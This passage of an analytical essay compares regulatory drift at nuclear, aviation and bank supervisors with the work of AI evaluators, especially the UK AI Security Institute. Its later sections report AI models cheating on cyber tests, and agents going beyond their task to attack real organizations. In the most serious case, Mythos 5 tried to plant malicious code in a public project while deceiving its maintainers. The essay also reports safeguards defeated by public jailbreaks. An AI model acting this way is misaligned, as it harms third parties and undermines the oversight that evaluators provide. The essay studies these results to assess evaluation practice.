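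Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which started work in September 2012 and is outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. In 2013 it introduced tougher standards and applied them to existing reactors, which had to pass a new review before they could restart. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, and kept the ban until the end of 2023. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it couldn't rule out an active fault underneath. The reactor's owner had to show that the site was safe, whereas the engineers before the Challenger launch had felt they had to prove that launching was unsafe.

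These decisions are good evidence that an entrenched relationship between a regulator and an industry can change, but not that the change will last, since any agency created after a disaster has strong public support for being strict. In February 2023 the authority approved a new system that allows some reactors to run for more than 60 years. One of its five commissioners, Akira Ishiwatari, voted against it, objecting that the new system wasn't based on any new scientific or technical finding and didn't make reactors safer. The majority replied that it would inspect old reactors regularly, and that how long the country should use nuclear power was a question for politicians.

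### When is a looser limit better science?

As American reactors age, their valves leak more and radiation makes the steel of the reactor vessel more brittle. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets limits on this wear. In June 2011 the Associated Press accused the agency of loosening the limits to keep old plants within the rules. *AP Aging Nukes (Part-1)* (Donn, 2011) reported that officials had repeatedly decided the original rules were stricter than necessary.

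The investigation described a recurring pattern in which equipment no longer met a requirement, the industry and the government studied the problem, and they concluded that the old limit was too cautious and relaxed it, which put the plant back in compliance. For example, the NRC had allowed valves to leak up to 20 times as much as it originally permitted, according to ProPublica's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Faces Fresh Scrutiny for Bending Safety Standards*. Democracy Now! adds that in 2010 the agency eased the safety margin for radiation damage to reactor vessels.

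The NRC and the plant operators replied that better knowledge allowed them to reduce these margins safely. That is plausible, because engineers who set a limit for a new technology have little data and so add a generous margin. Decades later they have measurements from working reactors and better models of how steel ages. An industry institute accused the AP of "selective, misleading reporting", according to the Lincoln Daily News (2011). As an example of its own strictness, the NRC cited the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska, where its inspectors had found faults in the flood plan in 2010 and increased their oversight while the plant corrected them. The following year the plant was ready for severe flooding on the Missouri River.

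The timing of the changes fits both explanations, although it looks suspicious. A captured regulator would relax a limit when a plant was about to exceed it, but an honest regulator might do so then too, because nobody pays for a detailed study of a limit that no plant is near.

The number of limits a regulator has loosened doesn't by itself show whether it has drifted. If four in five of the original limits were too strict, a regulator that reviewed five of them and judged each correctly would loosen all five about a third of the time. It would loosen 20 out of 20 only about 1% of the time, so a long run of loosening would be much stronger evidence of drift. But outsiders would need the full list of reviews, including those that left a limit alone or tightened it, because a list of only the loosened limits would look the same whether or not the regulator had drifted.

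The safety record cannot settle the question either. No American reactor vessel has failed since 2011, but roughly 100 reactors over 15 years provide only about 1,500 reactor-years of experience. Even if the true failure rate were an intolerable 1 in 500 reactor-years, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in that time.

The NRC could have made the dispute easier to resolve by stating, before each study, which results would justify loosening a limit and which would require tightening it. Independent engineers could then have checked whether it followed its own plan. Without such a plan, outsiders have to judge the science behind each limit separately, which few people can do. The AP's evidence is a good reason to check those studies, but it doesn't show that the NRC was wrong about any particular limit.

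### How much of this applies to AI?

All these regulators had legal powers that AI evaluators lack. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX in December 2018, and the NRC had already drafted its order. So a law that gives an evaluator access to models, or even lets it block a release, wouldn't by itself keep the evaluator's standards from slipping.

Legal power can increase the pressure to be lenient. The NRC's staff had to think about FirstEnergy's finances because their order would have closed the plant. The UK institute has less reason to worry that publishing an alarming result will cost a company a fortune, because the company can still release its model. If ministers or the institute gained the power to stop releases, companies would have much more to gain by disputing the institute's findings. That isn't a good argument against such a power, since an evaluator without one may find a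 serious danger and be unable to act on it. But it would make sense to decide what evidence would justify a block before the first company asks for an exception.

Drift is probably easier in AI because the field lacks mature engineering standards. Because the NRC's old leakage limit was a written number, critics could say that the agency had allowed 20 times as much. There is no comparable limit on how often a model may take an unauthorized action. Boeing's employees had conflicts of interest, but they were checking the aircraft against the FAA's rules. AI companies write the risk thresholds for their own models, and the UK institute assesses models against those thresholds, so in this respect the institute has delegated more than the FAA did.

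An honest AI evaluator will also have better reasons than the NRC to revise its standards often, because the field is young and many early tests were crude. Frequent revision lets the evaluator learn more, but it also makes unjustified changes easier to hide. If it is hard to tell justified changes from unjustified ones in standards for steel, which engineers have studied for well over a century, it will be harder in standards for the behavior of a model released last month.

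AI products also change much faster than aircraft. The 737 took fifty years to reach its twelfth derivative, while OpenAI released three notable models between July and November 2026. An evaluator therefore has many more occasions each year to accept something slightly worse. But it also has more chances to see its predictions fail, and the people who made the early judgments may still be there to remember them, whereas probably nobody who certified the first 737 was still there to review the MAX.

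The pace also makes small updates a problem. Boeing wanted MCAS to look like an addition to an older system, and its staff had written that this would mean less scrutiny. An AI company could likewise present a new model as a minor version of one that the evaluator has already tested. The version number would be a poor guide, since a modest update can add an important ability or make a known weakness easier to exploit. An evaluator should base the amount of retesting on what the model can do, which it can't know without some testing.

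The regulators' reliance on company information is probably the part of these cases that applies best to AI. Boeing's simulator result could have changed how the FAA judged MCAS, and the NRC could learn little about the state of the reactor lid from FirstEnergy's records. An AI company likewise sees its model throughout training and knows about internal incidents that an outside tester may never hear of. The UK institute can run its own experiments on a model, which is better than reading a manufacturer's paperwork. But if it has only a few days with the model, it may not think to run the test whose result worried the company's staff.

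Aircraft regulators can also learn from crashes that they made a mistake, and AI evaluators can't count on similar evidence. Two similar crashes within five months made the flaw in the 737 MAX impossible to ignore, and investigators could trace both to the same software. If an AI model helped someone carry out a cyberattack, the victim might never learn which model was used, and the evaluator that had judged the model's safeguards adequate might never learn that its judgment was wrong.

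## What happened to bank supervisors and credit rating agencies?

Researchers usually study aircraft and nuclear regulators after something has gone wrong. Bank supervisors leave a fuller record, because they grade thousands of American banks on the same scale year after year, and most of those banks never fail. Economists can use the grades to measure how strict a supervisor is, but they have to account for banks having some say in who supervises them.

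In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a new federal supervisor after its previous supervisors had increased their scrutiny of its property appraisals and criticized one of its riskier types of loan. If weak banks seek out a lenient supervisor, that supervisor may give more bad grades than a strict one whose banks are sound.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) got around this problem by studying banks that two supervisors examined in turn. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, state and federal examiners alternate visits to banks with a state license, usually 12 or 18 months apart. The federal examiners come from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank, or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The aim was to spare banks two examinations in the same year.

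Both supervisors apply the same rules and give banks a CAMELS rating from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bad rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and prevent it from merging or opening branches.

The comparison is fair because the schedule doesn't depend on how the bank is doing. A bank may get worse between visits, but this is as likely to happen before a state visit as before a federal one, so the changes even out across thousands of banks. In effect, the study estimated

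rating = b + q + d × F

where b is the bank's usual rating, q is the general movement of ratings in that quarter, and F is 1 for a federal examination and 0 for a state one. If d is above zero, federal examiners are stricter.

Across about 45,000 examinations of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010, d was 0.095. That is as if federal examiners gave about one bank in ten a rating one point worse than state examiners would have. Ratings rarely change, so this is a substantial gap, about a third of the usual variation in a single bank's ratings. It is easier to see in the decisions to change a rating:

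| Decision | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrades | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

Federal examiners made 1.6 times as many downgrades as state examiners, and 2.2 times as many to the levels that signal real concern. The gap was widest for management, the part of the rating that leaves the most room for judgment. An AI evaluator without written thresholds must rely on that kind of judgment for much of its work.

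During federal turns, banks held slightly more capital, reported more bad loans and made slightly lower profits, probably because the examiners made them recognize losses sooner. Their lending grew just as fast, at least in the short run, so there is no sign that the stricter examinations restricted credit. Some of the banks' figures began to change in the six months before federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for the stricter supervisor. If so, the true gap between supervisors is larger than the measured one.

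The main evidence that the state supervisors were the ones in the wrong is what happened to the banks. The gap between the two supervisors was larger in states where more banks failed, where banks had repaid less of their bailout money from the 2008 crisis, and where the FDIC sold troubled banks' assets at steeper discounts. For an individual bank, a gap wider by one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) went with a 40% higher chance of later becoming a "problem bank", one rated 4 or 5. The study found this even after accounting for the bank's average past rating.

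That last result is weaker than it looks, because examiners themselves decide which banks get a 4 or 5. A bank that federal examiners already disliked was more likely to get a bad rating from them later. Bank failures depend less on an examiner's opinion, but the link with failure rates disappeared once the study included the other measures. One of the four authors also worked for the New York Fed, part of the system that appeared strict in the results. The 2013 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* says that the inconsistency makes regulation less effective, while the version published in 2014 says that it "may" do so.

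Another of the study's tests comes closer to measuring drift, because it follows banks through a change in supervision. Before the rotation began, federal examiners took part every year. After they began taking part in only every other exam, the banks' ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed. The rotation was meant to cut paperwork, but it also loosened the standard without anyone announcing it.

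Agarwal and colleagues doubted one possible defense of the rotation, that it saves money by having one agency handle routine examinations and the other handle the rest. They doubted it because state examiners often raised ratings after federal examiners had lowered them. State examiners were also most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when banks most need a careful examination.

### Why were the state supervisors more lenient?

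Local unemployment explained more of the leniency than anything else the study tested. A rise of one standard deviation widened the gap by about half, which suggests that state supervisors were reluctant to crack down on banks when local jobs and credit were at risk. A bank in the same condition could therefore get a better rating in a recession than in a boom. States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave ratings closer to the federal ones.

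Fees may also have made state supervisors more lenient. State supervisors depend on fees that rise with a bank's size, while the Fed and the FDIC don't charge banks for examinations. State supervisors were about 30% more lenient, relative to federal ones, toward banks one standard deviation larger. But large banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily switch supervisors, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the fees.

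The history of credit rating agencies gives a cleaner test. These companies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and investors used to pay for the grades. Moody's began charging issuers (the borrowers who sell the bonds) in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of almost 800 corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. When S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

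S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in high fees or that had lower credit quality, where it had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer. If S&P had just been correcting earlier ratings that were too strict, it would have had no reason to favor those bonds.

The UK institute takes no fees from developers for its tests, but its access to unreleased models has some of the same effect as fees, since a developer can stop providing it. A private evaluator that charged developers for its reports would be much closer to S&P's position after 1974.

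### Do lenient examiners get the bank jobs?

Agarwal and colleagues collected the online résumés of former state examiners and found that states where fewer examiners had moved into finance were more lenient, by about 25% for a difference of one standard deviation. A simple theory of capture, in which banks reward leniency with jobs, predicts the opposite. The researchers' explanation is that financial companies hire capable examiners, who are also better at finding problems. A state's record of corruption convictions didn't predict leniency.

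*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, found that more regulators left for the private sector during periods of intense enforcement. This fits the idea that banks hire regulators for their expertise, because banks have more use for people who understand the rules when supervisors enforce them strictly.

Both studies compare whole states, so they can't show whether an examiner was lenient with the particular bank that later hired them. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia examined that question for rating agencies in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016). They found that analysts who left to work for a company they had rated had inflated its ratings before the move, relative to other agencies' ratings, but had not done so for the other companies they covered.

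So whether someone is judging a likely future employer seems to matter more than how many people move between government and industry. That is a problem for AI evaluators, because a specialist in testing frontier models has only a handful of possible employers and may have tested models from all of them. A bank examiner who wants to work in finance has thousands of possible employers and has examined only a few of them.

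### Inside the New York Fed

Ratings data can't show how a finding gets softened as it passes through an office. The New York Fed supervises some of the largest banks on Wall Street. After the 2008 crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why it had missed the danger. According to ProPublica, Beim could question anyone he liked, on the understanding that the results would stay secret.

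Beim's 27-page report of 2009 described examiners who were afraid to contradict their bosses, and managers who weakened findings through layers of review and a search for consensus. Some people thought supervisors were too deferential to the banks. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused. Beim also said that Fed officials had noticed risks building before the crisis and had held long presentations about them, but the meetings never ended with a decision to act.

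People who have just lived through a disaster may be too hard on themselves in hindsight. But they expected the report to stay confidential, so they had little reason to tailor what they said to the public. The commission investigating the crisis released it only in 2011, among hundreds of documents.

Beim urged the New York Fed to hire outspoken experts, even if some proved disruptive. In October 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a compliance lawyer, and placed her inside Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings.

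In January 2012, Goldman agreed to hold some shares for the Spanish bank Santander for a few years in return for a fee. The deal made Santander look better capitalized, and Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, called it "legal but shady". After the team had questioned Goldman's executives, one examiner worried that pushing too hard might "discourage Goldman from disclosing these types of things in the future". The law required Goldman to hand over whatever the New York Fed asked for, but the examiner was worried about what Goldman volunteered. An AI evaluator with a legal right to test models could have the same worry about an AI developer.

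Segarra spent most of her time on whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. After nearly seven months, she concluded that it had no policy that met the Fed's guidance. She and another examiner said that specialists stationed at other banks had agreed with her. Silva then learned that Goldman's code of conduct had a section on conflicts. He asked her why they couldn't "just say they have basic pieces of a policy" and add that Goldman had to improve it dramatically. Segarra said her superiors could overrule her, but she wouldn't change her conclusion. Silva fired her a week later.

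The New York Fed (2014) rejected the allegations "categorically". It said it had dismissed Segarra purely for her performance, that she had no previous experience as an examiner, and that senior colleagues had taken her concerns seriously. It also listed the reforms it had made after Beim's report. Dudley told senators that the tapes didn't show the Fed was "not working correctly" (Legal News, 2014). A judge had dismissed Segarra's lawsuit without deciding whether her account was true. Some colleagues had found her abrasive, and ProPublica heard some support for that in the recordings.

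The tapes don't establish why she lost her job. Silva was right that Goldman had something in writing, so the two were partly arguing about what counts as a policy. But the Fed's guidance called for a framework covering the whole bank, and two experts with experience as examiners told ProPublica that the code fell short of that. This written standard did not protect the finding once managers began to ask whether a weaker description would do.

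### Silicon Valley Bank

In the rotation study, the Fed looked especially strict, making 73% of the downgrades at the banks it shared with state supervisors. It was also the federal supervisor of Silicon Valley Bank, which had a California license and was far too large to be included in the rotation. Between 2019 and 2021, the assets of the bank's parent company grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew over $40 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

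The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, from its review of the failure, state that in 2020, 2021 and 2022 examiners identified weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk. The examiners did not issue a formal finding, which is a written notice of a problem the bank has to fix, until November 2022. They also planned to downgrade the bank's rating for this risk, but the bank failed before they finished.

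This was mainly drift in response. The examiners looked at the right risk three years in a row and saw a problem, so better measurement alone wouldn't have been enough. But they misjudged how serious the problem was. They also rated the bank's liquidity as strong from 2017 to 2021, even though the bank relied heavily on uninsured deposits.

Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing a bank. The Federal Reserve found no formal policy that required this. Examiners had inferred it from internal discussions and observed behavior. In 2021 they told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its information technology, which would have committed the bank to fixing problems. They then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. An outsider who read only the written rules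 would have missed this change in the standard.

A new team took over in 2021, when the bank became large enough for closer supervision. But the satisfactory ratings from its years as a smaller bank made it seem well managed by default, so the new team had to justify any downgrade against that record. Fed officials in Washington, who assess the regional supervisors, rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong" in 2022, so their review didn't catch the problem either.

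Examiners had 31 findings open against the bank when it failed, about three times the average for its peers, according to the Federal Reserve (2023). But about half concerned computer systems, data and outside suppliers, and only one concerned interest-rate risk.

That pattern supports a different explanation, that the examiners were busy with the wrong things. In a separate review, the Fed's inspector general (Fed OIG, 2023) recommended focusing sooner on each bank's most important risks. The law firm Davis Polk (2023) argued that the inspector general had not blamed a less assertive culture, so weakening banks' protections against their supervisors would be a mistake. Both explanations could be true, but distraction alone doesn't explain why examiners noted the interest-rate problem in three examinations before they issued a finding about it.

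### What examiners may flag now

Since 2025, American supervisors have been narrowing what examiners may raise. That June, the Fed told its examiners to stop assessing "reputational risk", the danger that a bank's activities will damage its public standing. In October, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises nationally licensed banks, proposed limiting formal findings largely to violations of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. The Fed published similar principles in November, telling examiners to focus more on material financial risks and less on procedures and paperwork.

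Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has said that the Fed was "distracted" before Silicon Valley Bank failed, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. She has a good argument, given the list of 31 findings. Interest-rate risk would certainly still qualify under the new approach. But in May 2022 examiners also issued urgent findings about the bank's board, internal audit and risk management. Such weaknesses often appear before any financial damage does, and examiners may now find them harder to raise.

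The agencies made these changes publicly and gave reasons, so this isn't the gradual, unnoticed drift that affected the examiners in San Francisco. Whether it is a justified recalibration depends partly on what went wrong there, which the Fed is investigating again. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the first review as rushed and limited in scope, and assigns the new one to an outside firm, Starling. In June 2026, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) objected that Starling had close ties to Randal Quarles, the former Fed official who designed the looser rules of 2019. The first review had partly blamed those rules, but Michael Barr, who led it, was Quarles's successor. In July, another letter published by the committee asked the Fed's inspector general to examine whether the new review was a waste of public money.

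The new limits also make the supervisors' records harder to interpret. If examiners issue half as many findings in 2027 as in 2024, banks may have become safer, or examiners may have seen the same problems and reported fewer of them. To tell the difference, the agencies could have a separate team apply the 2024 criteria to a sample of the 2027 examinations.

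## What do the British and American records show so far?

No other body grades the same AI models on the same scale as the UK institute, so nobody can measure its leniency the way Agarwal and colleagues measured the leniency of state bank examiners. Outsiders have only its public reports, and the detailed ones on named models begin in November 2024. If the institute has been getting used to bad behavior, the signs should appear in what it compares each model with, whether it names a threshold, how plainly it describes a finding, and what it recommends.

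### From dangerous abilities to bad behavior

The first detailed reports covered two models that the British and American institutes tested together before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The testers mostly measured the models' abilities and used other models as the baseline. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, the testers found that o1 posed cybersecurity risks similar to those of another OpenAI model, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet far outperformed other models in biological research.

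They also tested Sonnet's safeguards and defeated them in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, or tricks for getting around a model's refusals. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* notes that the testers called this consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. That context was accurate and useful, but it can also make a failure seem ordinary. Readers learned that Sonnet's safeguards were about as weak as other models', but not how strong they needed to be. The staff were therefore comparing models with their peers from the start, before they had much time to get used to such results.

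In 2024 the AI Security Institute said its tests covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, the abilities of autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. It has since added tests of alignment, which is whether a model does what people want when nobody is trying to misuse it. In November 2025 it reported on its alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it published an update to its methods for testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

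More testing is only weak evidence against drift, but these tests covered something the institute had not listed before, so they could produce alarming results that its 2024 tests would have missed. The changes in method, however, make it harder to compare newer models with older ones.

The clearest early finding about behavior came on 21 July 2026, in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The institute counted a model as cheating if it broke the rules of a cyber test, or went outside the test's scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut. It used an automated monitor to search the records of the tests, and every model it checked had tried to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, each from 475 test runs:

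| Model | Share of runs in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, chance could easily move a rate by 3 percentage points, so the three OpenAI models show no real trend. The gap between the two companies, about 13% against 8%, is probably too large to be due to chance. AISI likewise found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and suggested that training methods mattered more. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor can miss cases. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time.

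The institute reported all this openly and warned that cheating could do more harm as models improve, even at the same rate. But it didn't say what rate would be unacceptable. It mainly advised developers to train models not to cheat, which it said might not be easy. The five results could become a baseline by default. If the next model cheats in 10% of runs, it will fall in the middle of the range, and an evaluator could truthfully call it typical.

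### The incident of July 2026

Four days after that report, agents in another of the institute's cyber tests began acting against real people and organizations. On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed the events on 4 August.

The institute had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, as it usually did in such tests. In 10 of the runs it found 19 actions that went beyond the task. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers, one of whom spotted the code and rejected it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly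 avoided because people were watchful.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are a poor guide to how often each model misbehaves. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used what it had left behind, so the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence, because even if each of their runs had carried a 5% chance of such behavior, there would have been about a one-in-ten chance of seeing none.

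The institute said it had never before seen a model show autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It also listed reasons for caution, including errors in its own instructions that had led some agents to conclude that they couldn't complete the task without going outside its scope. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely, and neither company disputed the findings.

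The institute's advice was milder than its description of the incident. It told other evaluators to control internet access and monitor tests as they run, and told businesses to maintain basic security. It didn't ask either developer to delay or restrict a model. That was defensible because neither model was on sale in the form the institute tested, and the institute's own choices had contributed to the incident. But it is still unclear what a model would have to do before the institute would publicly advise against releasing it.

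### A judgment that nobody revisited

The incident report also contains the best British evidence of drift, which concerns the institute's own precautions. AISI explained that staff had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Like the Japanese tsunami standard, the rule stayed the same as the danger grew.

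The institute had also had a warning from an earlier test, described in the cheating report of 21 July, which staff had set up wrongly, making it impossible to solve. One model was so persistent that it used an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, and the institute strengthened its systems. But in the later tests, agents could still use the open internet, and some again had instructions that made the task look impossible.

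The connection is easy to see in hindsight. At the time, staff would have seen an attack on their own computers that their defenses had stopped, and they fixed what seemed to need fixing. The broader lesson was that a model stuck on a hard task might use the internet to act against someone else. NASA had likewise treated the burned nozzle ring of April 1985 as a separate problem.

Other testers were working in the same way. The institute described its settings as common practice, and on the day it disclosed the incident, OpenAI reported that its models had broken into a real website during tests by the security company Irregular. This makes the institute's mistake more understandable, but it also suggests that an outside evaluator isn't enough if it has the same habits as the companies and their contractors.

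The institute responded strictly, pausing its riskiest cyber tests and committing to three changes before restarting them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its testing, though more work remained. Internet access, which used to be the default in these tests, now needs a justification each time. NASA, by contrast, had kept waiving its own constraint on shuttle launches. The institute itself decided that it had met its conditions, although it had support from the National Cyber Security Centre. In August it said that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

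On 23 October the institute published a further investigation of why the incident happened. When introducing it, AISI (2026) stressed that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. For the full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran versions of the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked, it said that real people would be harmed. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

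Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that evaluators count such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model appears to think it is in a simulation. This removes an excuse evaluators could have used for years, since they could attribute almost any bad test result to the model knowing it was being tested.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day, gives the same count of nine runs out of 43 and states that the model's actions affected real people and organizations. When a developer and an evaluator both publish analyses of the same records, outsiders are more likely to notice if one of them is too lenient.

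### Have the institute's reports become softer?

Over two years, the wording of the main reports became harsher:

| Report | What the institute compared | How it described the result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint tests, late 2024 | New models with other models | Safeguards were weak, which was consistent with research on other systems |
| Cheating, July 2026 | Five models with one another | Every model tried to cheat |
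| Incident, August 2026 | The agents' behavior with what the institute had seen before | The behavior was new, sustained and potentially deceptive |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | A new model with two earlier OpenAI models | The new model made unsanctioned attacks more often |
| Letter to the Prime Minister, November 2026 | Current safety methods with what more capable models will need | There is no reliable evidence that the methods will be good enough |

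The September report is the most useful one for judging whether the institute has softened, because it criticizes a single company's newest product. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests the institute ran before GPT-6 Astra's release. The institute had other AI models simulate the whole environment, so nothing the model did could reach a real system. It again switched off OpenAI's cyber filters. GPT-6 Astra took part in unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. It did so in 29.2% of simulations, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

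This figure, GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% cheating rate, and Mythos 5's nine runs out of 43 come from different tests and count different things, so together they don't show that misbehavior is rising steeply. Only the comparison with the two earlier OpenAI models supports a claim about escalation, because it uses the same simulations.

OpenAI's *Safety Overview* is more favorable, reporting that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This and the UK institute's finding could both be true. Suppose nine tenths of a company's tests cover everyday restrictions, where the violation rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the rest cover cyber tasks, where it rises from 10% to 30%. The overall rate then falls from 10% to 7.5%, even though the rate of the more dangerous violations has tripled. An evaluator that relied on the developer's average would have missed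 this increase. The UK institute tested the more dangerous kind separately and published the result.

It did so on 28 September, four days after the news that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute. Staff inclined to soften a finding to keep access would have had reason to do so then. But the report probably didn't surprise OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, had included sections on the institute's tests 25 days earlier. A company may also mind a critical report less when it comes weeks after the launch.

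The bluntest document is the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November and published by the Prime Minister's office the next day. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes the letter's statement that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model always acts as its developers intend. This judgment is absolute and doesn't depend on how last year's models behaved. An institute that had got used to unreliable models would be less likely to write to a prime minister about them.

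The letter is weaker evidence that the institute would stand up to pressure, because it criticized no particular company. It also suited Burnham, who, according to The Straits Times, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on AI safety when Britain chairs it in 2027. A finding that embarrassed ministers, such as one about a model the government had just bought for public services, would be a harder test.

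The harsher wording as a whole is also limited as evidence that the standard has held, because the behavior became worse too, and staff could have grown less sensitive and still written stronger reports. Suppose a tester in 2024 would have rated that year's worst behavior 10 on a scale of alarm and the behavior of 2026 at 40. If staff are now half as easily alarmed, they rate the 2026 behavior 20. The public sees the institute's alarm double and concludes that its standard has held, even though staff are half as sensitive as before. There is no sign that this has happened in Britain, but ruling it out from the reports would require a fixed threshold.

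### What the institute keeps to itself

All of this evidence comes from tests that the institute chose to publish. Raconteur counted only two detailed published evaluations when the institute had tested 22 models, which it did not name. Between 18 December 2024 and 26 November 2025, AISI's list of posts has none devoted to tests of a particular new model. The Trends Report followed in December 2025 and was the institute's first public overview, according to the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*.

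The institute has published much more since. In 2026 it posted results for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, several Chinese models and both versions of Astra, the latest on 1 December. If it were becoming more reluctant to report, one would expect it to publish less.

But the number of reports doesn't show what share of its findings the institute publishes. Suppose it finds 10 serious problems one year and publishes 5, then finds 20 the next year and publishes 8. Readers see more problems than before, but the share published has fallen from 50% to 40%. To notice the drop, they would need a list of all the tests, though the list wouldn't have to include results.

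The government has declined to provide such a list. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the exchange.

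Keeping some results secret makes sense, because a detailed account of a weak safeguard would help people get around it. The reason for keeping the names of models secret months after their release is less clear. Under the current policy, a company can advertise that the institute tested its model, but the public may not hear about a model the institute never received. A newspaper revealed the decision to withhold Mythos 5.1.

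The institute's remit has also narrowed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put both safety and security in scope when it founded the institute in 2023. When the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name in February 2025, it said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was a political choice about priorities. Ministers announced it openly, so it wasn't gradual drift, and they didn't argue that new evidence showed biased systems to be less harmful, so it wasn't recalibration either. If models become more biased, the institute may not be the one to notice.

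The name change has probably mattered less than critics might have feared. Since then, the institute has studied how chatbots inform voters, how models persuade people, whether they flatter users, and whether they admit to being AI when asked. It has also done nearly all of its work on alignment and unsanctioned actions since the change. It now does more to measure the behavior that alarmed people most in 2026 than it did under its old name.

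### The US center's silence about American models

The American record is thinner, and the government itself caused much of the change. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the US center to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The center would continue testing models and working with other agencies.

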